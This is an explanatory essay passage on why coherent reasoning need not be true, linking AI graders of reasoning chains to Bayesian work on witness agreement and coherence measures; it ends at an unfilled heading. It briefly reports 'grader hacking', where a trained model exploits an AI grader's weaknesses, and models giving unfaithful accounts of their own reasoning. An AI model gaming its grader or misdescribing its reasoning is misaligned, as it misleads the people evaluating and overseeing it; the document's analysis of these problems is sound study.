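# Why coherent reasoning need not be true, and what that means for AI graders

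## AI graders, reasoning chains and what coherence means

An AI grader is a model that scores another model's output. That output often contains a reasoning chain, the written steps that lead from a question to an answer, and the grader has to judge the reasoning. It usually receives little besides the text of the chain. It can check from the text alone whether the chain is coherent, meaning that its steps are consistent and follow from one another, but a perfectly coherent chain can still end in a false answer.

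Philosophers were asking whether coherence is a guide to truth long before there were any models to grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the coherence theory of justification, on which a belief is justified because it fits with the believer's other beliefs. The standard complaint, called the isolation objection, is that fit is only a relation among beliefs, so it's unclear why it should be any guide to the world outside them. Since the mid-1990s much of the debate has used probability theory, and it has produced fairly definite results about when coherence is evidence of truth. Those results also apply to AI graders, but philosophers and engineers use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

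### What graders are for

The models in question are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. When asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model will typically write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce "chain-of-thought", the usual technical name for such reasoning. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and it also lets a grader read them.

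Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as any logic that scores some aspect of performance, whether it is code, a model or a person. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer arrives in an unexpected form. Human grading sets the standard but is slow and expensive. Models can handle open-ended answers, though Anthropic advises calibrating them against people. Here, "AI grader" means only a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: the grader scores one response (say from 1 to 10), picks the better of two, or scores a response against a reference answer. A reference answer is most useful where the grader may lack the facts.

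The most straightforward use of AI graders is evaluation. In one of Anthropic's sample tests, a customer-support model handles a refund. An AI grader checks that the model showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly, while ordinary code checks that the refund went through.

AI graders also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from a calculator or a set of software tests. Most other tasks have no such check, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a line of work that instead uses an AI grader to score each answer against a written list of criteria. The model can then learn to exploit weaknesses in the grader. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is now withdrawing,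 calls this "grader hacking" and says that it shows up when a model gets high marks from the AI grader but poor marks from human experts.

People or other models also read chains to oversee what a system is doing. Barez and colleagues used a model to classify 1,000 recent research papers on chain-of-thought. About 3.1% relied on the chains for safety purposes, such as human oversight or detecting deception, or to argue that a system was safe to deploy. Another 18.6% treated the chain as an account of the model's internal computation and built part of their method on it. These figures don't measure how often companies rely on chains in practice.

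Graders also differ in how much of the output each score covers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that gives a complete response a single score, and a process reward model as one that scores every step. An outcome reward model may read the entire chain, but its score often reflects only whether the final answer is right. This is a coarse signal for a long chain, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives as the reason for the move towards scoring steps. A general-purpose model can be prompted to do either job. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) list three versions of the task: decide whether the whole chain is correct, find the first wrong step, or judge one step given the question and the steps before it.

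None of these is the same as checking what happened in the world. A booking system's transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but as Anthropic points out, the passenger needs the reservation to exist in the database.

### The late parcel

A small constructed example will serve throughout. A customer wants a refund for a late parcel. The sender posted it on 3 March, it arrived on 17 March, and the rules grant a refund when delivery takes more than 12 days. A model handles the claim and writes this chain:

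1. The sender posted the parcel on 3 March.
2. The parcel arrived on 13 March.
3. Delivery therefore took 10 days.
4. A refund is due only when delivery takes more than 12 days.
5. Ten is not more than 12, so no refund is due.

The model misread the arrival date. Delivery actually took 14 days, so the customer should get the money. But every step after the misreading follows from what comes before it, the arithmetic is right, and the model uses the correct rule. A grader that sees only these five lines can't find the error, because only the postmark stamped on the parcel at arrival shows it, and the postmark isn't in the chain.

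If step 2 had 17 March and step 3 had 14 days, the chain would be just as coherent but would lead to a refund. This is a small example of what philosophers call the alternative systems objection, which holds that for any coherent set of beliefs there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it, so coherence alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### Five properties that come apart

The parcel chain has several virtues and lacks the one the customer cares about. It helps to have a separate name for each.

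Statements are *consistent* if they could all be true together. This is a weak requirement, as an example from Worsnip's encyclopedia entry *Coherence* shows. In it, someone believes that the cat has muddy paws and that it has not been outside. These beliefs are consistent, since there might be a tub of mud indoors, but they fit together less well than "muddy paws" and "has been outside" would.

The cat's owner lacks *coherence*, the degree to which statements support or agree with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces philosophers' main attempts to define support exactly. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required each belief to follow logically from the others taken together, a standard that hardly any real set of beliefs meets. In 1946, C. I. Lewis required only that the others, if true, make each belief more probable. In 1985, Laurence BonJour offered a list of criteria, including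 consistency and the number and strength of inferential connections, with deductions for unexplained anomalies. BonJour gave no rule for combining the criteria into a total, and later writers have proposed numerical measures instead.

Coherence in Lewis's sense does not require *deductive validity*. An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. Take three statements about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum the next day. Each is more probable given the other two, but none follows from them, and the money may have come from selling his car.

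A deductively valid chain may have little to do with how the model got its answer. A chain is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. When researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found it combining ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues cite this as an incomplete account, because the schoolbook method is a valid way to reach 95 but doesn't fully describe what the model did. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing faithfulness by altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer usually stays the same, the written steps are weak evidence about the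 computation behind them.

A faithful chain, one that reflects what the model relied on, can still be incorrect, as Nwadike and colleagues note. Suppose the model in the parcel case really did take the date to be 13 March, count the days from there and apply the rule. Its chain is then consistent, coherent, deductively valid from its premises and faithful, but the refusal is still wrong.

A flawed chain can also end in a correct answer. A model working on the triangle may compute the hypotenuse as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later and get the right perimeter. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction, and it isn't rare. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics problems. A grader that scores only the answer will therefore reward some bad chains.

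Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish between grounded and valid reasoning steps. A step is grounded if it is factually true according to the material the model was working from, and valid if it contains no error of inference. They give the example of the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. If the question itself gives the year as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If earlier steps say he was born in 1879 and died at 76, it is invalid, because those premises lead to 1955. Step 2 of the parcel chain is ungrounded. A grader can catch an invalid step by reading the chain, but to catch an ungrounded one it needs the source, which here is the postmark.

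Some key terms have special meanings in research on reasoning chains. Lee and Hockenmaier use "coherence" more narrowly than philosophers do. They call a step coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs, so "next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier explains where the 42 came from. They also note that many researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the question and the earlier steps, which differs from reflecting the model's internal process. Nwadike and colleagues call a chain valid only if its intermediate steps are correct, which logicians don't require for validity.

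The technical literature often uses "coherent" in another sense, which can cause confusion. Probabilities are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim and 40% sure of its denial is incoherent in this sense, because the two figures should add up to 100%. So is someone who is 70% sure that it will rain and only 60% sure that it will rain or snow. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tests the judgments of AI systems for this kind of coherence, which is about how one judge's probabilities relate to each other, not whether the steps of an argument support one another. Probabilities can also be coherent but misleading. A model that is 99% sure the parcel arrived on 13 March and 1% sure it didn't has coherent probabilities even if the parcel didn't arrive that day. In what follows, "coherence" means mutual support or agreement unless the text says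 "probabilistic".

### Three things a grader may reward

When a grader or a training method rewards coherence, it may be looking at any of three relations.

One kind of coherence is fit between the steps of a single chain. A grader rewards this when it checks whether each line follows from the lines above. A training method can also measure something similar without a separate grader. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes a technique called CoVo that measures, at successive points in a chain, how strongly the model favours that chain's own answer over the answers other chains reached. A chain that supports its own answer throughout earns a higher reward.

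Another is agreement between repeated answers to one question. The model answers many times, with some randomness in each attempt. The training method treats the most common answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest. Yang and colleagues stress that this majority answer comes from the model itself and can be wrong. Suppose the model attempts the parcel claim 16 times and misreads the postmark as 13 March in 11 of them. Those 11 attempts refuse the claim and earn 1 each, while the five that read the postmark correctly earn 0.

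The remaining relation is agreement between answers to related questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making this a general training objective. They define a function that scores a model's answers to a set of questions. In the simplest version, the score is 0 if related questions get suitably related answers and −1 if they don't. In one of their examples, a model learns the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" and must then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The first statement is false, since Japan has had several emperors after Meiji, but a model that accepts it and rejects the second still gets the top score.

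In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use relations of the same sort to label data without human help. Their method searches for a set of labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule, such as the rule that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right. Their study also shows that labels can obey such a rule and still often be wrong. Five people looked at pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picked the one by the man. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but they were right on only 60% of the test examples, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

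These relations can catch different mistakes. If the model misreads a postmark only occasionally, most of its repeated attempts will read it correctly and the majority answer will be right, whereas checking whether the steps in the one bad chain fit together would not reveal the error. But suppose a smudge makes the 7 look like a 3 every time. The repeated attempts all give 13 March. Asked related questions, the model answers that delivery took ten days, that the parcel arrived before 15 March, and that a nine-day limit would have meant a refund. All these answers agree because they depend on the same misreading.

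### Putting a number on the evidence

Whether a grader's approval should change anyone's mind, and by how much, is a question for Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then

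new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The proof is short. The probability that H and E are both true is P(H) × P(E | H), and the probability that E is true and H is false is P(not-H) × P(E | not-H). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds on H given E.

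Suppose, with invented figures, that a model decides 1,000 refund claims and gets 800 of them right. A grader reads the reasoning chains and passes the coherent ones. Nearly all the right decisions have coherent chains, but many of the wrong ones do too, so the grader passes 95% of the right decisions (760) and 76% of the wrong ones (152). The 76% is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong decisions it passes. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 / 0.76 = 1.25, which raises the odds that a decision is right from 4:1 to 5:1. In terms of probability, 80% of all the decisions are right, compared with about 83% of those that pass (760 of 912).

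How much a pass changes the odds depends on the ratio of the grader's pass rate for right decisions to its pass rate for wrong ones, so the 95% alone is not enough. If all the wrong decisions were like the parcel chain, with a misread date at the start and flawless reasoning afterwards, the grader would pass them as often as it passes the right ones. The ratio would be 1, and the odds after a pass would still be 4 to 1.

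## When agreement between reports is evidence that they are true

Suppose there is no postmark to settle when the late parcel arrived, but five neighbours remember it coming on 17 March. Their agreement would seem to be some evidence for that date, even if none of them had a good memory. C. I. Lewis examined this kind of case in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), and much of the later work on coherence and probability grew out of that book.

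### Lewis's unreliable witnesses

Lewis imagines several witnesses, none especially trustworthy, who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may confirm the story only slightly, and the story may have been improbable to begin with, but Lewis thinks the agreement makes it highly probable. A false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for several to tell the same one. Lewis compares that coincidence to drawing marbles from a very large lot and getting the only white one every time.

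The parcel example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the parcel was equally likely to have come on any of ten days, so 17 March has a probability of 0.1. Each neighbour names the right day with a probability of only 2/11, and one who gets it wrong is equally likely to name any of the other nine days. If the parcel came on 17 March, a neighbour will say so with probability 2/11. If it came on another day, a neighbour will say "17 March" with probability 9/11 × 1/9 = 1/11. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore 2.

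The odds on 17 March start at 1 to 9, and each independent report of that date doubles them. One report makes them 2 to 9, a probability of 0.18. Five make them 32 to 9, or 0.78, and ten make them 1,024 to 9, or 0.99. Ten people who agree and haven't influenced one another can therefore make a claim nearly certain, even if each of them is wrong more than four times out of five.

Lewis insisted on that proviso. A coherent story made up "the way a novelist writes a novel" would be no evidence of fact. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, also quotes Lewis's reason. If such a story were evidence, unreliable reporters could serve the truth by meeting beforehand and adjusting their stories until they matched, which is absurd.

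Suppose nine of the ten neighbours repeat whatever the first one says. Once the first has said "17 March", the others will say it whether or not it's true, so given the first report, each of theirs has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.18. Olsson credits the general point to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who showed in 2001 that adding witnesses who copy other witnesses doesn't change the probability that what they all say is true. The table compares these copyists with independent neighbours and with neighbours who pick one of the ten days at random, and so name 17 March with probability 1/10 whatever the truth is.

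| Matching reports | Independent, ratio 2 | Copies of one report with ratio 2 | Independent, ratio 1 (random guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Partial copying also makes agreement much weaker evidence. If a second neighbour copies the first half the time and otherwise answers from memory, two matching reports have a 0.19 probability of being true, compared with 0.31 if the reports are independent. Witnesses who don't copy can still agree on a falsehood if they share a source of error, as AI models often do.

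### What independence means

Two reports can be independent even if one helps to predict the other. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, gives the example of a leak in his bathroom. If his son reports a leak, his daughter becomes more likely to report one too, even if the children haven't spoken. This is because the son's report makes it more likely that there is a leak, and the daughter would notice a leak. If we defined independent reports as ones that don't help to predict each other, we would exclude every pair of witnesses who respond to the facts.

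The right condition is that the reports are linked only through the facts. Once we know whether there is a leak, hearing the son's report doesn't help us predict the daughter's. Probability theorists call this conditional independence, and it is what "independence" has meant here throughout. Olsson also distinguishes it from independence between the claims themselves. If "independent" meant that one claim had no bearing on the other, two witnesses who made the same claim could never be independent.

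### BonJour's challenge

Lewis thought that each witness needed some credibility, however little, for their agreement to count as evidence. He was mainly interested in memory, where each recollection is a sort of report about the past. He thought that if remembering something did not by itself give it some initial presumption of truth, no amount of agreement between memories would make them any more believable than the events of a daydream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this view as weak foundationalism, which holds that coherence can add to the justification of beliefs that already have a little but cannot justify beliefs that have none.

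Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that Lewis's own example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only explanation. BonJour thought this held even for witnesses known to be habitual liars, and wanted to apply the same reasoning to beliefs that come to us without inference, such as "there is a red book on the desk". If agreement could make such beliefs credible when none had any credibility beforehand, coherence would not need a foundation.

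Both sides appealed to intuition, and nobody settled the matter for over a decade. In 1997 Michael Huemer published a proof for two witnesses who say the same thing, and Olsson generalised it in 2002.

### The Huemer–Olsson result

Let A be a claim with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and let E1 and E2 be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The dispute concerns three conditions:

- Independence: P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A), and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).
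- No individual credibility: P(A | E1) = P(A), and P(A | E2) = P(A).
- Joint support: P(A | E1, E2) > P(A).

A four-step proof shows that joint support is impossible when the other two conditions are met. BonJour is usually read as holding that it is possible.

1. By Bayes' theorem, hearing E1 multiplies the odds on A by P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not-A). If E1 has no individual credibility, the odds don't change, so this ratio must be 1. The same goes for E2.
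2. Hearing both reports multiplies the odds by P(E1, E2 | A) / P(E1, E2 | not-A). The top of this fraction equals P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | E1, A), and independence turns that into P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A). The bottom becomes P(E1 | not-A) × P(E2 | not-A) in the same way.
3. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore the product of the two separate ratios, 1 × 1 = 1.
4. The odds on A stay where they were, so P(A | E1, E2) = P(A), and there is no joint support.

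Each additional independent report with no credibility also multiplies the odds by 1, which is why the last column of the table never changes.

Coherent reports often differ in content. In James van Cleve's example, someone remembers a commotion outside one night, a smell of skunk, and reports of a skunk in the neighbourhood, and these memories support one another. Olsson's generalisation covers this kind of case. Suppose Helen says that Robert, a robbery suspect, has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The two claims cohere because professional criminals are likelier than other people to have guns. Each claim can be true or false, and Olsson assumes that all four combinations are possible. If Helen's report has no credibility, she is equally likely to make it whether or not Robert has a gun, and the same holds for Peter's report and Robert's profession. The probability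 of getting both reports is then the same under all four combinations, so hearing them doesn't change the probability that Robert is a criminal with a gun, however well the reports cohere.

Coherence also makes no difference at the opposite extreme, where every report is certain to be true. As Olsson notes, the claims would then all have a probability of 1 whether or not they supported one another. Coherence can only help when reports are somewhere between useless and infallible.

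### Why the result can seem wrong

Many people find the result hard to believe when they think of a concrete case. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* describes one with ten suspects, all equally likely to be guilty, and twenty witnesses who independently name Smith. Each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Twenty liars are very unlikely to all pick Smith, so surely Smith did it, even though no witness seemed to have any credibility.

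These witnesses do have a lot of credibility, though. A truth-teller will name Smith if Smith is guilty, while a liar will name Smith only if Smith is innocent, and then only one time in nine, because there are nine false names to choose from. If liars and truth-tellers are equally common, a report against Smith has a probability of 1/2 if Smith is guilty and 1/18 if not, a likelihood ratio of 9. One such report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9.

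The ratio is 1 when each witness is nine times likelier to be a liar than a truth-teller, and the witnesses' agreement is then no evidence that their reports are true. Three liars have only a 1 in 729 chance of all naming Smith if Smith is innocent, but three witnesses are also 729 times less likely to all be truth-tellers than to all be liars. Tomoji Shogenji, whom Roche quotes, explained in 2005 that adding witnesses makes the coincidence less probable, but the chance that they are all truthful falls just as fast.

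The simple proof leaves out one part of BonJour's thought, that we can learn about the witnesses from their agreement. Olsson built a model that includes it, and Poston sets the model out in detail. Two witnesses were either both near the crime and are perfectly reliable, or both far away and name a suspect at random. There are again ten suspects, and a 10% chance that the witnesses were near. When the first witness names Forbes, the probability that Forbes is guilty rises from 0.10 to 0.19. When the second does too, it rises to 0.57, and the probability that the witnesses were near rises from 0.10 to 0.53. If a third witness from the same group also named Forbes, the probability of guilt would reach 0.93.

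So BonJour was right that agreement can make truth-telling the best explanation, and in this model it does so quickly. But the first report had already nearly doubled the probability of Forbes's guilt before there was another report for it to agree with. The only way to remove that initial credibility is to set the chance that the witnesses were nearby to zero, but then they are certain to be guessing, and their agreement does not make his guilt any more probable.

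### Huemer's change of mind

Huemer gave the 1997 proof the heading "Coherentism refuted" but later withdrew that claim, first in part in *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (Huemer, 2007) and then more fully in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), as Huemer's summary of the 2011 paper explains. The proof is valid, but Huemer now thinks a coherentist can reject its conditions.

Independence was the first condition to go. Its purpose was to exclude witnesses who copy, and a weaker condition can do that. Huemer requires only that, once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to concur if A is true than if it is false:

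P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A)

Two reports can together be evidence for a claim even when neither is evidence for it on its own. Suppose two neighbours report when a parcel came. If it came on 17 March, half the time both say so and half the time neither does. If it came on another day, exactly one of them says "17 March", and it's equally likely to be either. Each neighbour names 17 March half the time whether or not it's the right date, so one report alone is no evidence of when the parcel came. But if both name 17 March, the parcel must have come that day.

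The example also shows the problem with this way out. If neither neighbour mentions 17 March, that date is again certain. Huemer proved that whenever two reports are useless alone but raise the probability together, the absence of both must raise it too. The first report's separate effect is zero, averaged over whether the second witness concurs. So if the claim becomes more probable when the second concurs, it must become less probable when only one of them speaks. But the second witness's silence also has no effect on average, so if it lowers the probability when the first witness has spoken, it must raise it when the first hasn't. It is hard to see why two people's failure to mention a date should be evidence for it, or how the neighbours in the example could match when the claim is true and differ when it is false, unless they were coordinating.

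The example satisfies Lewis's definition of independence, which requires only that, if the claim is false, one report does not make the other more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the irony that this definition is too weak to refute BonJour. Lewis's conclusion needs the stronger condition that later writers supplied.

To avoid the unwanted consequence, Huemer redefined "no credibility" as well. On the new definition, a witness has none if the probability of A stays the same when that witness asserts it and the other one doesn't. The revised conditions are consistent with joint support and no longer imply that silence is evidence. However, they save this version of coherentism by allowing each report to have credibility in Lewis's sense, which Lewis said reports needed. Before we know whether the second witness will concur, the probability of A given the first report is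 an average over two cases. The probability is above its starting value if the second witness concurs and unchanged if the second witness doesn't. The average is therefore above the starting value, so the first report is some evidence for A by itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that a defence that replaces both conditional independence and the original definition of "no credibility" departs from the way people normally apply probability. Conditional independence is a standard tool in philosophy and computer science, and the original definition is the most widely used one. Huemer thinks probability theory alone doesn't refute coherentism, but he finds coherentism implausible for other reasons.

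### What BonJour may have meant

Perhaps BonJour never made the claim that the proof refutes. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, points to the remark about habitual liars, where BonJour describes reports with "negative credibility" as much more likely to be false than true. This suggests that a report with no credibility is as likely to be true as false, with a probability of 0.5. On the proof's definition, such a report leaves the claim's probability unchanged. The two definitions agree only if the claim's probability was 0.5 before the report.

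Read this way, BonJour's claim is often correct, and it doesn't conflict with Lewis's. The neighbours with terrible memories have negative credibility in Roche's sense, since any one of their reports is probably false, yet when ten of them agree, the probability that their report is true is still 0.99. Whether the claim holds for liars depends on how often they lie. With ten suspects, witnesses who name a false culprit 80% of the time have a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and five of them agreeing on Smith makes Smith's guilt 86% likely. At 90% the ratio is 1, so their agreement has no effect. At 95% the ratio falls below 1, so each additional witness who accuses Smith makes Smith's guilt less likely.

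This reading removes what was distinctive about BonJour's theory, which was supposed to differ from Lewis's in not needing credible reports. In a 2005 passage that Roche quotes, Olsson considers someone who has no idea whether a source is reliable and so gives both possibilities the same probability. If the source could have reported more than two things, those equal probabilities already make each report somewhat credible, as they did with the witnesses against Smith.

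Roche replies that coherentists can accept that reports are credible in this sense, because their thesis is about justification. A person's belief can be a good sign of the truth even if that person isn't justified in holding it. In a case adapted from BonJour, Norman is reliably clairvoyant but doesn't know it, and he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The fact that he believes this makes it more probable that the President is there, but he has no reason for the belief, and a coherentist would say that it isn't justified.

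*Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism* (McGrew, 2015) draws the same distinction but objects to calling Lewis a weak foundationalist. Lewis held that we can be certain of seeming to remember something, but have to infer whether it happened. That is strong foundationalism, and the slight credibility Lewis asked for is only how strongly the seeming memory supports the event having happened. Roche and McGrew seem to be right that the theorem can't settle which theory of justification is correct, though it does show when agreement makes a claim more likely to be true, which is what matters for judging someone else's reports.

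### Poston's replies

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, argues that the trouble comes from measuring coherence by probabilities. Poston uses ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard that divides a set of statements into accepted and rejected ones. In Poston's simplified version, a division earns a point for accepting a hypothesis along with a piece of evidence that it explains, and a point for accepting one of two rival hypotheses and rejecting the other. When a single witness of unknown reliability reports A, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain the report equally well, so both score 2. With two witnesses, the evidence also includes the facts that they gave the same report and had no observed contact, and Poston concludes that truthfulness then scores higher. This fits the pattern BonJour described,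 in which agreement between reports is evidence of their truth even though a single report is not.

But the tie in the first case isn't the same as a likelihood ratio of 1. If it means that the report is as likely to be true as false, it is a large increase for a claim that started at a probability of 0.1, as in Roche's reading of BonJour. If it means something else, the scores don't measure the claim's probability, which is what the dispute was about. ECHO also has foundations, because one of Thagard's principles gives descriptions of observations some acceptability of their own, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the theory as a form of weak foundationalism.

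Poston's other paper, *Coherence & Confirmation*, still uses probability and argues that coherence can change which reports count as evidence. One night Poston noticed an odd shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that the boy's six-year-old sister said "Oh, it's a snake". The children were always pretending about animals, so Poston had given none of this any weight. After the third event he saw how all three fitted together, and a search of the room turned up a snake. Poston argues that each event was irrelevant when considered alone, and that their coherence revealed that they had been relevant.

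Some who heard the story objected that an ideal reasoner would have become very slightly more suspicious at each stage. This seems plausible, since toddlers do sometimes say "snake" because there is one. Poston accepts the theorem in any case. By the time the agreement raises the probability of a snake, each report raises it too. Poston adds a way for someone who was certain that the reports were noise to stop being certain. Under the usual rule for updating probabilities, no evidence can lower a probability of exactly 1, so Poston borrows a different rule. A second version of the proposal doesn't need the borrowed rule, because it treats "the evidence is coherent" as a separate statement that one can learn. Poston concedes that this version's conditions allow coherent reports to raise the probability of the claim, lower it or leave it unchanged.

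Agreement between reports can show people that they were wrong to ignore a source. But an innocent explanation for the agreement would show just as effectively that they were right to ignore it. If the six-year-old had been repeating her brother's word, the same three events would have been just as consistent with an empty bedroom.

### Amplifying credibility

If two independent reports each raise the probability of a claim, their agreement makes the claim more probable than either report could alone. Each report has a likelihood ratio above 1, so the product of the two ratios is larger than either. The reports must be independent because two pieces of evidence that each support a claim can otherwise cancel out, or even count against it, when combined.

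Coherence between independent reports, then, amplifies the evidence each one provides. Ten bad memories can make a date nearly certain if each is slightly better than a guess. If the neighbours had only been guessing, their agreement on 17 March would have been a coincidence, and the date would have remained as uncertain as before.

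## Why no measure of coherence guarantees a higher chance of truth

Independent and slightly credible witnesses become more believable when they agree, but closer agreement does not always make them more believable still. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for deciding which of two stories is more coherent. Two theorems from the early 2000s show that, on fairly weak assumptions, no such formula can guarantee that the more coherent story is the likelier one, even when the witnesses for both stories are equally good.

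### Two formulas for coherence

The probability that all the statements are true doesn't work as a measure of coherence, because it can be the same for statements that agree completely as for statements that agree only partly. Suppose again that the late parcel was equally likely to have come on any of ten days, from 10 to 19 March. If two neighbours both say "17 March", the probability that both are right is 0.1. If another two say "16 or 17 March" and "17 or 18 March", the probability is also 0.1, because both are right only if the parcel came on the 17th.

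In 2002 David Glass and Erik Olsson independently suggested measuring overlap instead:

overlap(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This is the probability that both statements are true, given that at least one is. It runs from 0, when the statements can't both be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Tomoji Shogenji had proposed a different formula in 1999:

ratio(A, B) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

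Shogenji's ratio is the probability that both statements are true divided by what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Unrelated statements score 1, statements that make each other less probable score below 1, and there is no upper limit. For larger sets, both overlap and Shogenji's ratio start with the probability that all the statements are true. Overlap divides this by the probability that at least one is true, and Shogenji's ratio divides it by the product of their individual probabilities.

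| What the two neighbours say | Probability both are right | Overlap | Shogenji's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 March" and "17 March" | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| "13 to 17 March" and "13 to 17 March" | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| "16 or 17 March" and "17 or 18 March" | 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.5 |

The formulas rank the last two rows in opposite orders. Overlap is higher for the neighbours who agree completely on something vague, while Shogenji's ratio is higher for those who agree partly on something more specific. *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson 2005) suggests that overlap measures how far statements agree, and Shogenji's ratio measures how striking the agreement is. If ten neighbours all say "17 March", the overlap is still 1 but the ratio is a billion.

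Branden Fitelson's 2003 measure averages how strongly the different parts of a set support one another. It gives the top score to any set of logically equivalent statements, so it matches the overlap measure on the first two rows. Many other measures exist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is nothing like a consensus on which is best, but the theorems don't depend on which one we choose.

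### The penguin argument

An earlier argument against coherence, made by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield in 1994, uses no formula. They pointed out that we can often make a set of beliefs more coherent by adding a belief that explains the others. But each added belief could be false, so the larger set is less likely to be true as a whole. They concluded that coherence is not truth-conducive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler example than their detective story. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These statements fit together badly, because most birds can fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, and all three statements fit together well.

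Invented figures can illustrate the two effects. Suppose that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals, of which 100 are birds and 500 cannot fly. Only four of the birds cannot fly, and two of those four are penguins. Before any testimony, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.004. The probability that Tweety is a bird, cannot fly and is a penguin is 0.002. Adding "penguin" therefore halves the joint probability, yet it raises Shogenji's ratio from 0.08 to 20.

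Overlap falls instead, from 0.007 to 0.003. Adding a statement to a set can never raise its overlap, because the addition can't raise the probability that all the statements are true or lower the probability that at least one is. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, regard this as perhaps the most serious objection to the overlap measure, since "penguin" plainly makes the other two statements fit together better.

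Luc Bovens and Olsson found the mistake in Klein and Warfield's argument in 2002. We know about Tweety only because three people have told us things, and the fact that they did so is evidence too. The right comparison is therefore between

P(bird, cannot fly | Jane's report, Carl's report)

and

P(bird, cannot fly, penguin | Jane's report, Carl's report, Rick's report).

The probability that all three reports are true can be higher than the probability that the first two were true before the third was made. Suppose that the three people speak independently, and that each is ten times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false. The probability that Jane's and Carl's reports are both true is about 0.06 when only they have spoken, and the probability that all three reports are true is about 0.23 once Rick has spoken too. Before Rick speaks, either Jane or Carl is probably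 wrong, because 592 of the animals fit exactly one of their statements and only four fit both. Rick's report makes it more likely that the animal is a penguin, and the penguins are among those four.

Olsson uses the term "propositional fallacy" for assessing the coherence of bare statements when what we have is reports. A better definition, which avoids this fallacy, says that a measure of coherence is truth-conducive if, whenever one set of reported claims scores higher than another, its claims are also more likely to all be true given the reports, other things being equal. The reports must be independent and have some individual credibility, since coherence is no help otherwise. The witnesses must also be equally reliable in the two cases, because otherwise the less coherent story could easily be more likely to be true if its witnesses were more reliable. Philosophers still disagree about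 what else should be equal.

### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

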